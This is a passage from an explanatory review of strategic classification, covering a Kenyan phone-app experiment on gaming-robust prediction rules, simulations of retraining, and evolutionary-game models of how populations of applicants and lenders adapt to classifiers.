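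The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks the app paid participants for a single activity, such as sending texts. Paying one US cent per text led participants to send about 25 more texts a week, whereas paying one cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. The researchers used these responses to estimate a quadratic cost for each activity, so a participant's best change is the payment per unit divided by the cost's curvature, as in the two-number model.

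They then calculated the "strategy-robust" rule that a Stackelberg leader would choose, which has the smallest error after people have responded to it. To predict income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, because people can so easily change how many texts they send.

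In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, for instance if the app guessed they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the standard or the robust rule, and either kept it secret or disclosed its exact weights with a calculator. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars. Payments averaged about $3.

| What the app predicted | Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
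|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Standard | 3.24 | 3.87 |
| Income | Robust | 3.23 | 3.66 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity together | Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity together | Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Across all predictions, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The robust rule, when disclosed, had an error only 8 percent higher than that of the secret standard rule. An owner that has to publish its rule can therefore avoid much of this added error by anticipating how people will respond.

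This is the most direct evidence here that anticipation helps against real people, but it is not strong. For income, each combination of rule and disclosure had only 74 to 91 person-weeks of data. Participants who saw the income rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged, but the standard errors were 9 and 15, so both changes could be due to chance. Once participants had seen a disclosed rule, they never went back to a secret one for the same prediction, so disclosed weeks tended to come later. Even before anyone had a reason to change their phone use, it explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income. Some of the robust rule's advantage may come from its smaller weights, which could explain why it also did slightly better when the rules were secret.

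The estimated costs correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better when disclosed, but predicted the margin less accurately. For the disclosed standard rule, the predicted error for income was 4.66 and the actual error was 3.87. Across all predictions, the predicted error was 4.34 and the actual error was 4.93.

An owner that cannot run such an experiment might ask experts instead. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to payments. The manipulation costs implied by their answers were lower than the experimental estimates but had a correlation of 0.75 with them. Experts may therefore be able to identify which features are easiest to manipulate, even if they misjudge how easy it is.

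### Retraining instead of anticipating

Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining rather than testing it on the Kenyan participants. In the simulation, people responded fully to each new rule. The first rule had a squared error of 0.27 before anyone responded and 3,961 afterwards. When the owner retrained on the data from all earlier rounds, the error fell to 626 after one retraining, 8.4 after two and 2.1 after a hundred. The robust rule had an error of 1.94 from the start. With weekly retraining, a hundred rounds would take almost two years.

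When the owner used only the latest round, its rule kept alternating between high and low weights on the most easily manipulated feature, much as the 2004 spam filter had.

An owner can also combine anticipation with retraining. When Björkegren and colleagues doubled the estimated costs and ignored how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another, the robust rule's error rose from 1.94 to 10.8. Two rounds of retraining then reduced it to 2.5. Even with an inaccurate estimate of people's costs, the owner avoided the very large errors at the start.

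### People who misjudge the rule

The calculator in the Kenyan app showed participants exactly what each change would earn. Without such help, people may misjudge how much each feature counts. User studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) support this. In the paper's model, people who misjudge the weights put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which can help or harm the classifier's owner compared with fully rational responses.

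Suppose, for example, that a lender gives two features weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and changing either one by $m$ costs an applicant $\frac12m^2$. A rational applicant changes them by 0.8 and 0.2, which raises the score by 0.68. An applicant who thinks both weights are 0.5 raises it by only 0.5. One who thinks the first feature has a weight of 1 and the second has none raises it by 0.8. If none of these changes makes repayment more likely, the first mistake helps the lender and the second harms it.

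*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also rejects the assumption that people are fully rational. It models their responses with prospect theory, in which people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

The two sides can still settle despite such mistakes. Suppose the applicants in the two-number model perceive the lender's weight as $k$ times its true value. Inflation then harms the lender with strength $c$, but applicants respond with strength $kc$. With $a=b=1$ and $c=2$, the condition for partly opposed aims holds for any $k$ between 0 and 2. The two sides therefore still approach a resting point, though a different one, if applicants underestimate the weight or overestimate it by less than a factor of two.

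### How fast each side moves

None of these studies measures how fast both sides adapt, though the Colombian records come closest. The drop at 47 appeared within about a year after officials learned the formula, and it grew until 2001. The government kept the old index until 2003 and introduced further versions in 2011 and 2020. Colombia therefore seems to be near the fast-population limit. But the 2003 revision changed the questionnaire and the formula and made the formula secret, so it was not a small gradient step on a loss.

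In Kenya, the researchers observed responses within a week but did not retrain the rule. In the loan simulation, the ratio of 500 steps to one was the researchers' choice. An experiment like the Kenyan one could measure the effect of speed directly by retraining the rule every week for some randomly chosen participants and every month for others. If people respond strongly enough within a week, the simulation suggests weekly retraining on only the latest data would make the weights alternate.

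## 2025: populations that change by imitation and selection

A population can respond to a classifier even if nobody in it works out a best response or takes small steps towards one. An applicant may copy a friend who got a loan, and a customer who gets poor recommendations may leave. Biologists developed evolutionary game theory to model this kind of change. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in a study of conflict between animals, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026).

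### Replicator dynamics

Let $p_k$ be the share of the population that uses strategy $k$, and $F_k$ the strategy's average payoff. Under **replicator dynamics**, the share changes according to

$$\dot p_k=p_k\,(F_k-\bar F),$$

where $\bar F$ is the average payoff in the whole population. Strategies that pay more than average spread, and the others decline.

Suppose 20 percent of applicants inflate their scores and get an average payoff of 3, while the rest do nothing and get 1. The average payoff across all applicants is $0.2\times3+0.8\times1=1.4$, so the share of inflaters initially grows at a rate of $0.2\times(3-1.4)=0.32$ per unit of time. After 0.1 units, the share is about 23.2 percent. A rare strategy spreads slowly because there are few users to copy, and a strategy that nobody uses cannot spread at all, however high its payoff would be.

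In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) describe two ways the equation arises. In the first, satisfied users invite friends from their own group and dissatisfied users drop out, so each group grows or shrinks at its own rate. A group's share then changes at the group's growth rate minus that of the whole population. In the second, people compare themselves with someone they meet at random and, if that person is doing better, switch to that person's group with a probability proportional to the difference.

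People who imitate others can jump from one score to another. An applicant with a score of 640 who copies one with 680 goes directly to 680, whereas in the gradient-flow models he would have to pass through all the scores in between.

The equation also assumes that anyone can copy anyone. In *The impact of transparency and imitation over complex networks in strategic classification*, Barsotti and Santos (2026) let people copy only their contacts. If people copy the most extreme behaviour they see, they change their features more in denser networks, and this effect is stronger for gaming than for honest improvement.

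### Groups that grow when the classifier serves them well

In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, a classifier's owner keeps retraining it on its current users. The users belong to groups that change in size but whose data stay the same. A group's payoff is the classifier's accuracy on its members, so users and owner both want accurate predictions.

Suppose the language school from earlier has two groups of students, A and B, with different native languages. The best cut-off for group B is 10 points higher than the best one for group A. Each group's best cut-off places 95 percent of its students correctly. Accuracy falls with the square of the distance from that cut-off, reaching 75 percent at the other group's best cut-off. The school uses the cut-off that is best for its current mix of students, and students who were placed well tell friends with the same native language about the school.

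| Share of group A | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 82.2% | 91.8% |
| Nearly 100% | 95% | 75% | 95% |

Nothing changes when exactly 50 percent of the students are from group A. If slightly more are, the cut-off moves towards what suits group A, which makes the group grow further.

Saig and Rosenfeld prove that this happens generally if retraining always finds the classifier with the fewest expected errors. They assume that each group has a different best classifier and that accuracies change continuously with the groups' shares. Under these conditions, overall accuracy never falls, and every stable resting state has only one group left. Resting states with several groups may exist, but a small disturbance can end them. The theorem covers replicator dynamics and many other processes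 in which better-served groups tend to grow.

The proof treats overall accuracy as a function of the two groups' shares of the population. For any fixed classifier, this function is a straight line, because overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies weighted by their shares. Retraining picks the most accurate classifier for the current shares, so accuracy after retraining follows the highest of these lines, which together form a curve that bends upward. The slope of the curve is the difference between the two groups' accuracies. That difference also determines which group grows, so the population always moves toward higher overall accuracy. Because the curve bends upward, its peaks are at the ends, where only one group is present.

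So some members of a population can end up worse off even when their objectives align with the classifier's. Every student wants the correct course and the school wants to place every student correctly, but placement accuracy for group B falls from 90 to 75 percent as its members leave. The school's overall accuracy improves partly because it no longer places the students who left. Levanon and Rosenfeld's definition of alignment would not capture this, because it assumes a fixed population.

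The larger group can be the one that disappears. If the questionnaire is 10 points less accurate for group B at every cut-off, group A takes over whenever it starts with more than 25 percent of the students. Group B could therefore start with 70 percent and still vanish. If group A starts with only 20 percent, it vanishes instead, and the school ends with an accuracy of 85 percent when it could have had 95 percent with group A. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the school ends at the best state.

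A good alternative makes a group quicker to leave, as lower accuracy does, but it also limits the harm of leaving. Students who move to a school that places them just as well lose little, while patients with no other hospital may lose a lot. Saig and Rosenfeld don't treat coexistence as good in itself, and mention that consumers can benefit when a market settles on one video format.

At a Nash equilibrium of this game, all surviving groups have the same accuracy. An auditor who compared only the current users would therefore find no disparity, even if the classifier had driven a group away. An online summary of *Evolutionary Prediction Games* describes this happening in a simulation with income data from California, New York and Texas. The accuracy gap between groups shrank from about 2 percent to 0.2 percent because the New York group had disappeared.

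### How imperfect training can keep groups together

The theorem assumes unlimited data and computing power. Real training methods make systematic mistakes, and some of these mistakes favour whichever group is smaller.

With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case, two groups can coexist stably but with slightly lower accuracy than either would have alone. Suppose there are two types of case. Type 1 makes up 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, and type 2 the reverse. In each group, a fifth of the labels on the common type are wrong, and all the labels on the rare type are correct. If the classifier trains on group A alone, the formulas of Saig and Rosenfeld give it an accuracy of 74.4 percent on group A and 80 percent on group B. Group B does better because most of its cases are type 2, for which group A's labels are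 all correct. If a few members of group B joined the population, they would therefore multiply. The groups settle at equal size, with 73.1 percent accuracy for both, compared with 74.4 percent for either group alone.

Coexistence can also benefit both groups. Training with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights tends to neglect the rarer class. If the rare class differs between two groups, training on both together cancels the two biases. Saig and Rosenfeld construct a case in which this mixed state is stable and gives both groups their highest accuracy. The result depends on the penalty setting. At 10, the mixed state is beneficial but unstable. At 100, it is beneficial and stable. At 1,000, there are five equilibria, three of them stable.

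Their experiments used real images and simulated changes in group size. In the first, one group had four times as many even handwritten digits as odd ones, and the other group had the reverse ratio. The researchers replaced 20 percent of the labels on each group's more common digits with wrong ones, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would match only 84 percent of the labels. A neural network that had nearly memorised its training data kept both groups in a stable mix and was 80.4 percent accurate.

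The second experiment used 60,000 small photographs, with the originals in one group and their mirror images in the other. The network's accuracy was 93.5 percent for both groups when they were equally large and 92.6 percent for a group on its own. Each group gained from the other's presence, but the mix was unstable, as in the theorem.

To stabilise such a mix, Saig and Rosenfeld train the classifier as if the shares were on the opposite side of the target. If the language school has 60 percent from group A and wants 50, it trains as if it had 40. Accuracy is then 87.8 percent for group A and 91.8 percent for group B, so group B recovers. To train this way, the owner multiplies each example's weight by its group's pretended share divided by the group's real share. The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would favour the larger group. The method worked in a simulation with the photographs,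 where both groups ended up better off than they would have been alone. With this method, the school would stay at 90 percent accuracy when it could have reached 95, so it has a reason not to use it.

These results describe where the process ends, but getting there could take a very long time. The model also leaves out newcomers who join regardless of accuracy, and a steady flow of them would keep a badly served group from disappearing.

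### A lending game with faking and improvement

Couto and colleagues apply replicator dynamics to populations of lenders and applicants whose interests partly conflict. Lenders copy one another's thresholds, and applicants copy one another's behaviour. Good applicants, who would repay, choose whether to adapt, which means raising their score honestly at some cost. Bad applicants, who would otherwise default, choose between faking a higher score and improving enough to repay.

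A lender can set a low, medium or high threshold. A low threshold accepts everyone and is never better than a medium one, so Couto and colleagues leave it out. In the baseline game, a medium threshold stops none of the four kinds of applicant, and a high threshold stops all except good applicants who adapt. The lender gains 10 by approving someone who repays and loses 50 by approving someone who defaults. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, adapting or improving costs 5, and faking costs 1. Each cell gives the lender's payoff, then the applicant's.

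| Lender's threshold | Good, does not adapt | Good, adapts | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10, 50 | 10, 45 | −50, 49 | 10, 45 |
| High | 0, 0 | 10, 45 | 0, −1 | 0, −5 |

For bad applicants, faking is always better than improving, by 4, so they end up faking. When half the applicants are good, all 8,000 starting points that Couto and colleagues tried led to the same state, in which lenders are strict, good applicants adapt, and bad applicants fake without success. The lenders make no errors, but every good applicant loses 5 by adapting to get a loan that a lenient lender would have granted anyway. If bad applicants could also do nothing, they would, and the outcome for everyone else would stay the same.

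A second stable state appears when good applicants are common enough. Lenders are lenient, good applicants save themselves the effort, and bad applicants fake and get loans. With a gain of $g$ from a repaid loan and a loss of $\ell$ from a default, the share of good applicants must exceed

$$\frac{\ell}{\ell+g},$$

which is 83 percent for the numbers in the table. Above this share, a lender earns more by approving everyone than by turning away good applicants who haven't adapted.

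### Detecting fakers and advising rejected applicants

Couto and colleagues then assume that lenders with a medium threshold recognise every faker. Improving now becomes worthwhile once 8 percent of lenders are lenient, because the loan is worth 50 and improving costs only 4 more than faking. From 96 percent of starting points, the process ends with lenient lenders, good applicants who need no extra effort and bad applicants who improve.

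Perfect detection is a strong assumption, as Couto and colleagues acknowledge, but given the payoffs, much less would help. If lenient lenders caught only a tenth of fakers, faking would bring in 5 less on average, more than the 4 it saves. The good outcome would then be stable, but the strict state would remain stable too, so lenders who started strict might never leave it.

The other remedy is recourse, telling rejected applicants what they would have to change. In the model, strict lenders then approve bad applicants who have improved, but they still catch fakers. Lenient lenders still cannot detect faking. When half the applicants are good and every strategy starts with an equal share, all bad applicants end up improving. About 65 percent of lenders end up strict, so all good applicants still have to adapt.

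From other starting points, the process cycles. In one run, 85 percent of lenders started out lenient and only 10 percent of bad applicants were faking. Good applicants soon stopped adapting. Lenient lenders made faking attractive, and as faking spread, strict lenders did better and became more common. Improving then became worthwhile again, so faking declined. But strict lenders were still rejecting good applicants who hadn't adapted, so lenient lenders became more common again and the cycle restarted.

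At the cycle's centre, 92 percent of lenders are lenient and 20 percent of bad applicants fake. Once the good applicants have stopped adapting, the equations keep one quantity constant along each path, so each starting point lies on its own closed loop. The limit cycle in Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien's work, by contrast, draws in paths that start elsewhere. The lending cycle is therefore more fragile, since a small change to the model could turn its loops into spirals. On average, the cycle is better for applicants than the strict baseline, because most good applicants get loans without extra effort and most bad ones improve.

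### Why faster lenders can end up with more gaming

Couto and colleagues also let lenders adapt $s$ times as fast as applicants. In the baseline game, this changes which resting state the process reaches, but not where the resting states are or whether they are stable. They set the share of good applicants to 85 percent and the gain from a repaid loan to 20, and left the other payoffs as in the table. The share of starting points that led to the state where lenders are lenient and faking succeeds was 30 percent at $s=1$ and 52 percent at $s=5$.

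The reason is that the outcome depends on how quickly lenders adapt relative to good applicants. If all bad applicants already fake, leniency is better for lenders as long as more than 44 percent of good applicants have not adapted, and not adapting is better for good applicants as long as more than 90 percent of lenders are lenient. Suppose half the lenders are lenient at the start and 80 percent of good applicants have not adapted. At $s=1$, good applicants adapt so quickly that the lenient share only reaches about 57 percent before strictness becomes the better choice, and the process ends in strictness. At $s=5$, the lenient share passes 90 percent while about 65 percent of good applicants have still not adapted. Those applicants no longer have a reason to adapt, so leniency becomes permanent.

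Each lender switches to whatever earns more at the time, but lenders as a group would have earned more by waiting. They make 9.5 per application in the lenient state and 17 in the strict one. Applicants do better in the lenient state, where they average 49.85 instead of 38.1. The combined total is higher in the lenient state, where faking succeeds, at 59.35 against 55.1. These totals leave out any harm a default does to the borrower.

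The 30 and 52 percent figures are shares of an evenly spaced grid of starting points, so they aren't probabilities for a real market. Speed doesn't affect the final state when only one stable state exists, as in the baseline game with equal numbers of good and bad applicants.

When Conger and colleagues (2023) simulated a population and a classifier with competing objectives, every run in which both sides kept adapting ended in the same state, so the classifier's speed affected only the path. The population's swings were largest when the classifier was slow, which suggests that faster retraining is safer and seems to conflict with the lending game. In both models, a slow classifier gives people time to move further before it reacts. In the simulations they later move part of the way back, but in the lending game strictness benefits the lender once good applicants have had time to adapt, and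 the process ends in a different state.

The number of resting states depends mainly on who can respond to the classifier. In the competing simulations of Conger and colleagues, only people who gain from errors respond, and the classifier then corrects for their movement. In the lending game, good applicants respond too, and their behavior and the lenders' reinforce each other. When lenders are lenient, applicants don't need to adapt, which in turn makes leniency profitable. The same feedback made the aligned version of the two-number model run away. Here shares must stay between zero and 100 percent, so the process stops at one of two extremes.

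Couto and colleagues also compare their result with that of Zrnic and colleagues, who found that a fast-moving owner did at least as well as a slow one in their examples. Couto and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from having many lenders instead of one. Foresight is probably just as important, because applicants who copy whatever works at the moment never learn to hold back, whereas the slow population in Zrnic and colleagues' study does.
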